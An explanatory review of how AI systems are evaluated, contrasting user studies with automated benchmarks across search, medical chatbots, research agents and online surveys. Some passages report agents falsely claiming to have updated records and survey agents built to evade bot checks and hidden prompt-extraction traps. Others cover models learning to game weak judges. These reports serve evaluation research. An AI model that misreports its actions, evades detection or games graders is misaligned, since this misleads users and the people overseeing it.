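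uplift = people with AI ÷ people alone

synergy = people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone

If people succeed 20% of the time alone, the AI succeeds 60% of the time alone, and the two together succeed 50% of the time, uplift is 2.5 (50/20) and synergy is 0.83 (50/60). The AI helps people a lot, but they would do even better by submitting its answer unchanged.

Researchers cannot ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so they have to use safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% statistical power, since missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They consider their uplift ratio comparable across measures, including quality ratings, but on a scale from 1 to 5 it cannot exceed 5, their example of the smallest uplift worth worrying about. The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds,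 which they treat as a sign of an entirely new capability. In a small group, one participant's luck could determine whether the ratio is infinite.

### The dispute over search engines

Moffat, Thomas and Scholer observe in *Users Versus Models* that researchers choose a metric because they believe it is linked to how well users would do. Researchers in information retrieval were already arguing about this in 2000, and several groups tested the belief over the following decade.

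In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000), Hersh, Turpin and colleagues compared two formulas for ranking newspaper articles. They first ran both on 14 topics from earlier TREC experiments and computed average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the list. The newer formula, a version of Okapi, scored 0.385, which was 81% higher than the standard formula's 0.213.

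They then recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students to search on six new topics, three with each formula, through the same interface. For one topic, participants had 20 minutes to find as many countries as possible that import Cuban sugar. Across the six topics, they found an average of 39% of the correct instances with Okapi and 33% with the standard formula. This relative gain of 18% came entirely from the sugar topic and could easily have been chance (p = 0.226).

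When the researchers ran the formulas without users on the six new topics, Okapi's advantage was also only 18%. The average gain for users was therefore about as large as the gain in those scores, so the study is weaker evidence against batch testing (scoring systems without users) than it appears from the 81% figure. The results for individual topics are stronger evidence against it. On the topic of countries with declining birth rates, Okapi's average precision was more than four times as high, but users did no better with it. On two other topics its precision was lower, and users did no worse.

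Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, had 24 people answer factual questions with two systems whose average precision was 0.27 and 0.35. Users of the better system did not answer significantly more questions, but users of the weaker one sent three times as many queries.

The tasks could explain these results, since finding every instance of something or answering a question involves much more than finding relevant documents. *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks* (Turpin and Scholer, 2006) therefore used simpler tasks. Thirty people searched on 50 topics using prepared lists of results with average precision from 0.55 to 0.95. With better lists, people did not find one relevant document significantly faster, and they found only slightly more relevant documents in five minutes.

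Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues (2008), in *The Good and the Bad System*, suspected that large differences between users had hidden real effects in earlier studies. They ran 56 topics through three search engines and, for each topic, kept the engines with the highest and lowest average precision. The scores averaged 0.20 for the better engines and 0.05 for the worse ones. Fifty-six students then had seven minutes per topic to save relevant documents, without knowing which engine they were using.

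| Average per topic | Bad engine | Good engine |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents saved | 2.21 | 3.37 |
| Minutes to save the first one | 1.83 | 1.47 |
| Queries sent | 4.09 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 4) | 2.04 | 2.34 |

All four differences were statistically significant. But the engine counted as "good" varied by topic, so the gap was wider than a researcher would normally get by improving a real system. The count of relevant documents also included only those that TREC's assessors had judged relevant, and the same judgements had determined which engine was "good". When Al-Maskari and colleagues counted everything users saved, users still saved more with the good engines over all 56 topics (5.31 versus 3.96), but the effect was less consistent in smaller sets of topics.

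In *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010) studied people's preferences rather than their search success, and found that people tended to prefer rankings that scored better on evaluation measures. This supports using the scores to predict which results people will like, but people may prefer a ranking that doesn't help them find more.

Smith and Kantor (2008), in *User Adaptation*, tested whether people make up for a bad system. Thirty-six participants looked for good sources on 12 topics using Google, and the researchers secretly degraded the results for two of the three groups during the middle four searches. One group saw only results from rank 300 onwards, and the other did on most queries but sometimes got better results. Neither group found significantly fewer good sources than the control group or took significantly longer.

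Smith and Kantor's data are too imprecise to establish their conclusion that people with the degraded systems were as successful as the others. For the group whose results always started from rank 300, they estimate a loss of 0.6 good sources per search, with a standard error of 0.41. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.4 to a gain of 0.2, which is wide given that the average search found only 1.7 good sources.

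The evidence that people changed their behaviour is better. The same group sent more queries per minute, and both groups with degraded results marked a larger share of the good sources they saw. Smith and Kantor acknowledge that people with plenty of good sources may have stopped after choosing a few. In the group whose results always started from rank 300, a larger share of the sources people chose were bad.

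### How both sets of findings can be true

The size of the gap between the systems is part of the explanation. The systems in the first two studies differed by about 18% and 30% in average precision. When Al-Maskari and colleagues looked only at the 14 topics where their engines differed by about 30% or less, they found no significant difference in how many relevant documents users saved either.

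This cannot explain Turpin and Scholer's result, because their lists differed widely in quality. But even their worst lists were fairly good. A list with average precision of 0.55 will usually have a relevant document near the top, and someone who needs only one has little to gain from a better list. Al-Maskari and colleagues' bad engines were far worse. With these, users found their first relevant document at about rank 8, compared with rank 3 with the good ones. Improvements probably help users more when a system is poor than when it is already adequate for the task.

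The metric also has to suit the task. Al-Maskari and colleagues found that precision in the first ten results best predicted how quickly users saved a relevant document, while precision in the first 200 best predicted how many they saved. Average precision predicted both less well.

Finally, a worse system can harm users in ways other than making them less successful. Turpin and Hersh's participants needed more queries, and one of Smith and Kantor's groups chose a larger share of bad sources. A study that recorded only the number of correct answers would have missed both effects.

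These findings support a moderate case for user studies. Systems with better scores often help users more, but how much more depends on the task, the starting quality and how hard users are willing to work. The results may not apply to AI search, because users can skip the bad links in a list of 20 but have less to choose from when they get one written answer. Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models.

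### Is user error just noise?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that user error is noise. If people forget to mention a symptom or misread a reply, the model is not at fault, and a better interface would solve the problem. On this view, a user study mostly measures the current chat interface, while a benchmark measures the part of the system that will last.

Some user error is random. Paid participants get bored and misread instructions, and Al-Maskari and colleagues blame such variation for the failure of earlier studies to find effects. Random errors average out as researchers add participants, but many of the errors in user studies are systematic. In the car study, most of the people whom GPT-3.5 misled after a single query had pasted in the question unchanged. Adding participants would have made the estimate of that mistake more precise but would not have removed it.

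A better interface may well reduce such errors, but a benchmark that tests only the model cannot measure this. Spatharioti and colleagues had to test with participants to find that highlighting doubtful measurements helped, and that about four in ten people still chose the wrong car even with both colours.

The objection is strongest against the argument about what users tell the system. A chatbot that reliably asked for missing symptoms would make real conversations more like benchmark questions, and user studies would find a smaller gap. The objection is much weaker against the argument about learning and dependence, because an easier interface could make people rely on a chatbot more, and the student who learned no algebra may have had no trouble using the chatbot.

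## The case for automated benchmarks, and where user studies are weaker

A developer with two versions of a search agent may want to know by tomorrow which one is better. A user study takes longer, because someone has to write tasks, recruit participants and wait for them to finish. With an automated benchmark, the developer can run both versions overnight on the same questions, and use those questions again to test the next version a month later.

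A benchmark can also detect much smaller differences than a user study can. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses for each chatbot in their medical trial. Two groups of that size can reliably show a difference of about 8 percentage points when success rates are near 50%. The detectable difference is probably larger in practice, because this figure treats the responses as independent and most participants gave two. ResearchQA, a benchmark described in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has 21,400 research questions from 75 fields. If an evaluator marked each answer right or wrong, that many questions could reliably show a difference of about 1.4 points. Both systems also answer the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them question by question, which usually makes the test even more sensitive.

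Automated benchmarks can include tests that would be too dangerous to run on people. For example, an evaluator can describe a brain haemorrhage to a chatbot in a thousand different ways and count how often it recommends rest. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) ran 470 conversations of 50 turns each to provoke failures in agents for finance, healthcare and programming. Some agents said they had updated a record when they hadn't called the tool that does so. A user would see only the reassuring message, but the log of the agent's actions shows that it never called the tool. Bousetouane's company makes the testing software, but anyone with the log can check this kind of finding.

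### A benchmark for research agents

Research agents search many sources and write long reports with citations. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure how much of a subject such a report covers in *DRBench Pro*. They chose two Wikipedia articles from each of 24 subject areas and followed the links from each article up to three steps away, using Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, to choose which links to keep. The resulting 48 trees averaged about 1,500 entries each.

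The model made three research tasks from each tree, 144 in total, with each task covering ten main branches. For each task, it wrote a general research request and turned every link into a criterion, which produced 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per task. For a task on beekeeping, a criterion might be whether the report explains how a certain mite harms colonies. The agent receives only the request, not the criteria.

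Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then reads the report and judges whether it satisfies each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Only full satisfaction counts. The researchers combine these verdicts into two scores. Breadth gives the ten branches equal weight. For depth, they give more weight to the branches that the report develops furthest, and reduce the credit for a distant fact if the report skips the link leading to it. The overall score for a task is

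coverage = √(breadth × depth)

A report with a breadth of 36% and a depth of 64% therefore gets 48%. The researchers tested 16 agents, including these:

| Agent | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.1 | 61.9 | 57.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 49.1 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia | 46.6 | 50.4 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.1 | 54.0 | 47.8 |
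| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 40.0 | 54.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, with its own web search | 31.1 | 44.1 | 36.5 |

The separate scores help developers find faults. For example, Perplexity's agent explores its chosen topics about as deeply as Grok but covers fewer of them. Qwen3.8 Max appears twice because the researchers also ran it with their own search tools on a copy of English Wikipedia from July 2026. Both runs used the same model, so the 11-point gap between them must come mainly from how it searched and organised the work. Part of the Wikipedia run's advantage may be due to the criteria, which also come from Wikipedia. Because the copy is fixed, researchers can repeat the test next year on exactly the same pages.

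*DRBench Pro* measures coverage. A report could score well while getting other facts wrong or citing the wrong pages, so evaluators need a different test for those errors.

### How a model checks citations

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) uses a program to split a report into sentences and pair each one with its citation. It then checks whether each link opens, which needs no model. Next, a model judges whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence, and then whether the page supports what the sentence says.

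*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from calculus. A report describes the Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cites an online textbook. The link opens and the textbook covers Taylor series, so the citation passes the first two checks. It fails the third because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions from two existing benchmarks. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of citations were on topic, but only 48% supported the sentence they were attached to. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of supporting citations, at 77%. A reader who opened a few links and saw pages on the right subject would trust the citations too much.

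The researchers also varied how much two of the models could search. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 tool calls, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares with working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%, so the models were still finding suitable pages but reporting them less accurately. Researchers could hardly have found this in a user study, because participants would have had to check hundreds of citations at each of seven search limits.

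These percentages probably exaggerate how many claims are wrong. A sentence fails if the page contradicts it, if the page does not mention the point, or if the judge is uncertain. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may be meant for only some of them.

### Delay, coverage and cost

Bean and colleagues collected their data between 21 August and 14 October 2024, submitted the paper in May 2025 and published it in February 2026. That same month, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one of the trial's three models, from ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026).

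Collecting the data took less than eight weeks of this period. Analysis, writing and peer review took the other sixteen months, so a company testing its own product could have had an answer much sooner. A late result is still useful if the problem lies in how people use chatbots rather than in a particular model. But only another trial can show where the problem lies, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users more.

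The trial used ten medical scenarios, all based on common conditions. The researchers acknowledge that results might differ for rare conditions or unusual symptoms. Recruiting more people would not solve this, since the 2,400 conversations already provided 240 per scenario. The researchers could have spread the same conversations over 100 scenarios, but doctors would have had to prepare ten times as many scenarios. ResearchQA's 21,400 questions cover a much wider range, although each one asks for information, with no patient who has to decide what to do.

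Paying participants was a small part of the cost. Paying 1,298 people £2.25 each cost £2,920.50, excluding any platform fees and payments to people the researchers had to replace. Staff time is harder to price. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action, four more listed the conditions a patient might have, and the team ran three pilot studies. If a doctor's time cost £80 an hour, the participants' pay would cover about five hours from each of the seven doctors.

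Benchmarks need skilled labour too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used about 500 hours of human labelling for 2,458 judgements to test how well models judge reports and programming work. But researchers can then test every new judge against the same labels without further labelling. They can also reuse the medical scenarios from a user study, which makes a second trial cheaper than the first, but they still have to recruit and supervise new participants each time.

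### Changing models and unusual participants

A company may update its chatbot while a study is running. If the researchers add participants to all groups throughout the study, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result averages two versions of the product. If they finish one group before starting the next, they cannot separate the effect of the update from the effect they want to measure.

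Researchers can reduce this risk by using the developer's programming interface (API) instead of the public website. Developers often offer dated versions of their models through the API, such as the August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini that Leung and colleagues used. GPT-4o also remained available there when it left ChatGPT. An open-weight model such as Llama 3 is safer because researchers can keep their own copy. These options don't help researchers who want to study the public product, with its current search tools and layout.

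The API can fail too. In the medical trial, two of the models began to time out, and the researchers replaced 98 participants. They also had to change their preregistered rule for when to stop collecting data.

Most online studies use a convenience sample, recruiting whoever is available on a panel. Bean and colleagues matched each group to the UK population on demographics, but people who take paid online studies may still be unusually comfortable with computers. This bias matters less for comparing two chatbots than for estimating how often the public would make mistakes with either, unless one chatbot suits experienced users better.

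Participants may also find a new tool exciting and try harder with it, or struggle with it at first and improve after a week. A single session cannot distinguish these effects from lasting ones. Other participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and try to help. Bean and colleagues did not tell participants which model they were using, which prevents favouritism between models, but the control group knew it had no chatbot. Wanting to please can easily raise a participant's rating of the tool, but it is less likely to help them choose correctly between an ambulance and a visit to the doctor.

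### Participants who use AI

A user study also depends on participants doing their own work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways language models can interfere with this. Participants may get help with some answers, hand the whole study to an agent, or behave differently because they expect AI to be involved. In a pilot study on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This does not prove that they used AI, but some answers included phrases like "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

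Unauthorized AI use by participants is especially damaging in a study of AI tools. Members of a control group may consult a chatbot when they should be using a search engine, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller. If an agent takes a participant's place, the researcher is unknowingly testing with a simulated user.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent from OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. The agent played a person with a given age, education and income, remembered its earlier answers, and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. The agent could also guess a researcher's hypothesis and produce data to support it. With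 enough such agents, even a preregistered study could appear to confirm a false prediction.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) criticise Westwood for withholding the code and object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than joining a panel, passing its identity checks and taking part for months without raising suspicion. Their distinction is fair, although one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Evidence on how many agents are active on panels has to come from the panels themselves.

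Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best such evidence. They put 12 possible checks into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person to measure how often real people fail them. They kept the five checks that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed, and counted failing any one of them as a sign of AI.

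| Respondents | Failed at least one check |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% |

With 200 respondents, Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than that of people tested in person. Some who failed on the panels may also have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. A study funded by Prolific found even less AI, flagging under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that outsiders cannot test Prolific's detection tool. Both studies found by far the highest rate on Mechanical Turk, so the choice of panel matters a great deal.

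Contamination can also change a study's findings. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI, Mechanical Turk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. Without the respondents who failed a check, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference from the in-person group was no longer significant.

### What the checks catch

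*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on the same survey. Between October and November 2025, 3,242 Prolific participants listed five things they associated with AI, rated their trust in it and described their expertise. In early 2026, the researchers had nine kinds of agent complete the survey 40 times each. They told every agent to play a person of a given age and sex, to ignore hidden instructions and never to paste text.

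The survey contained 18 checks, two of which measured time. Three kinds of agent were fully open, with a downloadable model and free software to control the browser. Two combined the free software with a commercial model, and four were complete commercial products. The table gives the share of runs that each of several checks caught.

| Check | Open agents | Mixed agents | Commercial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
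| Cloudflare, a service that blocks automated traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA, Google's bot score | 8–30% | 0% | 0–100% |
| Log of attempts to paste | 0% | 0% | 0% for two, 100% for two |
| Invisible box to tick | 50–70% | 80–95% | 3–100% |
| Hidden instruction to name a favourite ice cream | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden instruction to reveal the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Question about AI use | 0% | 0–40% | 0–8% |

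No single check caught every agent, but three together would have caught all 360 runs. The ice cream instruction caught every run by the open and mixed agents, reCAPTCHA every run by two of the commercial agents, and the paste log every run by the other two. This combination is easy to choose in hindsight, and someone who knew about the checks could instruct an agent to avoid them. The zero for Cloudflare is slightly unfair, because the researchers dropped one agent that could not get past it in a pilot.

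The agents' written answers differed from people's far more than their timing or ratings did. The open agents wrote the least human text, although their timing was closer to people's than the commercial agents' was. Rilla and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers include open-ended questions and analyse the text. But their measure compares the average agent with the average person, so it does not show how reliably anyone could identify a single fake answer. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors did little better than chance against agents that replaced the respondent entirely. Combining several clues from the respondent's behaviour gave better results.

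The cost of running agents protects surveys less than it once did. The open agents needed only a powerful home computer and electricity, and one of the mixed agents cost $0.04 per survey, while participants earned £0.75. But cheap agents are not necessarily hard to catch. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only one agent escaped every check it faced, and its designer knew the checks in advance. That agent cost $6.23 per run for a survey that paid $1, and it took nearly three times as long as a person. Both findings describe agents from 2026, and prices and abilities are changing quickly.

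### Remedies, and their side effects

Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to combine several checks and change them often, so that nobody can prepare for them. Researchers should also try the checks on people first, because more than 16% of the people tested in person failed some of the checks they rejected. The most effective check recorded typing and flagged text that arrived too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. It caught every commercial agent working alone and flagged none of the people tested in person.

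It also helps to tell participants whether they may use AI and to ask afterwards whether they did, as *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends. The agents in those experiments often admitted to being AI, and some refused surveys meant for people. But this doesn't protect a study against anyone who tells an agent to lie, as the low rates of admission in the table show.

Video attention checks are harder for AI agents to pass. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed one, compared with 17% of agent runs. Supervised sessions, by video call or in a laboratory, give the most certainty but require a researcher's time for every participant. They also raise the cost of the large samples that made online panels attractive.

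Some remedies interfere with what a user study measures. Blocking copy and paste is reasonable in an opinion survey, but people often paste text into chatbots. In the car study, pasted questions often led to GPT-3.5's mistake, so with pasting blocked, participants might have made fewer errors than they would at home. In a study of AI tools, it is therefore better to record pasting and allow it in the tool, while checking the final answers more strictly.

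### Where benchmarks are weak

Benchmarks also go out of date. Once the questions are public, later models may train on them, and their scores then partly reflect memory. Agents that search the web can also find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that come across pages about the benchmark. Some of these pages only name the benchmark, some repeat a question's context and others give the answer. Limiting the search to a fixed copy of Wikipedia prevents this, but it also makes the test less like ordinary use.

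Model judges are the other weak point. Researchers in information retrieval began to argue about them when language models became good enough to replace TREC's human assessors. In 2023, Faggioli and colleagues set out the arguments on both sides and considered ways for people and models to share the work. Clarke and Dietz argued in 2024 that models still could not replace human assessors. One of their worries was circularity. A search system could rank its results with the same model that later judges them, and so score well without being more useful.

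The best AI judges are now about as accurate as people when the criteria are clear. Peng and colleagues asked 18 models whether research reports and programming agents' logs met given criteria, then averaged each model's accuracy on criteria that were met and its accuracy on those that weren't. For research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% and human annotators averaged 94.5%. For programming logs, which were about seven times as long, the best model scored 89.4% and people scored 90.5%. They had first removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges would probably do worse on an unfiltered benchmark.

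In one of their examples, an assistant had secret instructions not to reveal passwords and not to mention this rule. When a user asked for a password, the assistant refused and explained the rule. The judge was supposed to check whether the assistant had kept its instructions secret, but it wrongly passed the assistant for keeping the password secret.

Citations are harder for automated judges to check. Leung and colleagues planted errors in a long report and tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.75 on whether the source supported the claim, and the differences between judges could easily have been due to chance. Among judges with similar scores, some accepted more bad citations and others rejected more good ones. The percentages that Onweller and colleagues report may therefore depend on their choice of judge, although they reviewed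 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. Their comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages if the judge is equally strict with all of them, but it may not be, since earlier research has found that judges tend to favor longer answers and answers from their own model.

Such biases do more harm when developers train on the judge's scores, because a model can then learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Leung and colleagues cite research in which training with a weak judge produced gains that disappeared when stronger judges graded the results. Clarke and Dietz had feared a similar outcome for search. A stronger judge would reduce this problem, but Peng and colleagues measured strength by agreement with annotators who could see the criterion, and people who use a report to make a decision may need something that none of the criteria mention.

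## Does a model's own score predict what its users achieve?

Developers usually publish how well a model does alone, but a hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know how well people will do with it. A model-alone score could predict how often users succeed, which of two models helps them more, or which questions they will get wrong, and it may predict one of these well and another badly. The most direct tests are the medical trial by Bean and colleagues and ChatBench, a study of exam questions, because the researchers in both gave people and models the same tasks.

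### The medical trial

Each of the 1,298 participants worked through one or two of the ten scenarios. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. Participants chose one of the five courses of action and listed the medical conditions they had considered. A list counted as correct if it contained at least one condition that the trial's doctors had suggested, and a course of action counted as correct if it matched the doctors' choice.

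Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models, 60 times per scenario. They added this comparison after preregistering the trial.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentions a relevant condition to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User lists a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
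| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group was more likely than the chatbot users to list a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the number of successes per failure, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded (odds of 0.5), the control group's success rate would be about 47%. The control group also more often named conditions from a list of the more serious possibilities. After beginning a scenario, 101 people dropped out, in similar numbers from every group, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

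No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing what to do next. Across all groups, 43% of choices were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and most mistakes were choices of too little care. Bean and colleagues tell the public on their website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with chatbots. The trial supports this for naming a condition but not for deciding whether to call an ambulance, which matters more to the patient.

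The gap between models and users also depends on the outcome. It was about 60 percentage points for naming a condition and about 13 for choosing a course of action. The models alone averaged 56.3% on courses of action, and for Llama 3 the gap there was not statistically significant. Part of the 60-point gap may come from the scoring rule, because listing more conditions gives more chances to include a relevant one, and participants listed 1.33 on average.

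### Where the right answers got lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given a whole scenario, but mentioned one in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. The 29-point gap represents users who never received an answer that the model could have given. Fewer than 34.5% of users included a relevant condition in their final list, so at most 53% of those to whom GPT-4o mentioned one went on to list one.

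Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people limited what the chatbot could suggest by asking narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress. One participant seems to have held back symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions against them.

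The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. In the full set of conversations, two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Thirty transcripts are enough to find such problems but too few to estimate how common each one is.

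The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that users listed, 38.7% were relevant, compared with the 34% or so expected from picking among the chatbots' suggestions at random. Users therefore didn't simply ignore good advice, but were barely able to tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. A chatbot that ranked its suggestions and explained how to tell them apart might have helped.

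A chatbot can also ask about symptoms that users leave out. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this with 13,917 people who described their own symptoms in the Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions to get more information. The questioning versions had about 28% higher accuracy on average, meaning that their list of five possible conditions more often included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a clinician. It made no significant difference whether the questions came from a standard medical interview or from the model itself.

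This is good evidence that users omit information partly because chatbots handle the conversation poorly, and that developers can reduce these omissions. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnosis, not what people concluded from it. The larger loss in the medical trial came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, and better interviewing would not necessarily reduce that loss.

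### Do medical exams predict it?

Developers often cite a model's scores on medical licensing questions as evidence that it knows medicine. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions from the MedQA benchmark, all involving the conditions in their scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's exam score with its users' success rate. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing a course of action. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

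Exam scores and participants' scores were also largely uncorrelated across scenarios, so the exam did not predict which scenarios would go badly. But the exam's 236 questions provide only about two dozen per scenario, which makes each exam score imprecise and weakens any correlation. The trial also had only three models, too few to show whether models with higher exam scores have more successful users. Command R+ was the worst of the three at identifying relevant conditions on its own. It mentioned them most often in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest. These differences between chatbots are small enough to be due to chance. Patients simulated by a language model also predicted the real participants' results poorly.

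### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models, into a user study. The questions covered mathematics from elementary to college level, physics and moral reasoning. Participants from Prolific answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. They could ask the chatbot anything, but had to send it at least one message per question.

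Half the participants could use the chatbot straight away (direct-to-AI), while the others first had to answer each question alone (answer-first). The published dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including some from two pilot studies, but the results below come only from the 650 people recruited for the preregistered study.

The researchers measured the model-alone score in two ways. In the letter-only test, the model had to reply with only A, B, C or D. In the free-text test, it received the question and options without further instructions, and GPT-4o extracted the answer from its reply. Across five sets of questions and two models, the letter-only score differed from the user-with-model score by 21 percentage points on average, and the free-text score by 10. In these averages, a score 10 points too high counts the same as one 10 points too low.

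Changing the format therefore removed about half of the error without changing the model or the users. A likely reason is that a model limited to a one-letter answer cannot work through a calculation. But the format does not explain all of the error. The remaining differences for GPT-4o were statistically significant in every set except moral reasoning.

Averages can hide good predictions for individual questions, so Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the free-text score and users' success across questions. It was 0.45 for direct-to-AI and 0.46 for answer-first, which means the model's score accounts for about 20% of the variation in users' success. The modest number of participants per question lowers the correlation, but it would still have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had been as accurate as the model on every question. The model's score was even worse at predicting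 how much the chatbot improved on people's unaided answers, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27.

### Why users narrowed the gap

GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 points in the free-text test. GPT-4o's users beat Llama's by only 9 points when they could go straight to the chatbot, and by 5 when they had to answer on their own first. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly, but the gap between their scores was much larger than the gap between their users' scores.

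People using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate than the model alone on 39% and more accurate on 44%. A weaker model makes more mistakes for users to catch, and users sometimes rephrased a question in a way that helped the model answer it.

Chang and colleagues studied how people went wrong with a capable model by looking at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 runs without a user. In more than 300 conversations about these questions, the user still gave a wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of those cases, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. Users had often asked a related question that left out something essential, such as a number in a mathematics problem. Only 34% of all conversations matched the benchmark assumption that the user enters the question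 nearly word for word, the model answers it and the user submits that answer.

In the medical trial, GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition in at least 48% of the cases where its user failed to list one. This may be higher than the 36% in ChatBench because the tasks differ. ChatBench's questions were multiple-choice, so users could match the chatbot's reply to one of four options. Users in the medical trial had no such list, and most of the conditions the chatbot suggested were wrong.

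In ChatBench's answer-first group, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and abandoned only 10% of their right ones, so the study doesn't show that chatbots make people worse at these questions. Both studies found that users did worse than a strong model alone, but only the medical trial found that they also did worse than people who didn't use one.

The size of the lead matters most to someone comparing two products. If a new model leads an old one by 3 points on a benchmark, and this lead shrinks in the same proportion as GPT-4o's did in direct use, about 1 point would remain. With success rates near 80%, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 25,000 independent answers per model. A benchmark can easily detect the 3-point lead, but it cannot show whether users would notice any of it.

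### The dispute over test formats

In 2026, a test of ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI had launched that January, led to a public dispute over the answer format. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 written cases in 16 versions each. They reported that it recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies. Their prompt told the chatbot not to ask questions and to answer with one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to an emergency department immediately. OpenAI replied that people typically use the product differently and that it is designed to allow follow-up questions, according to Advisory Board (2026).

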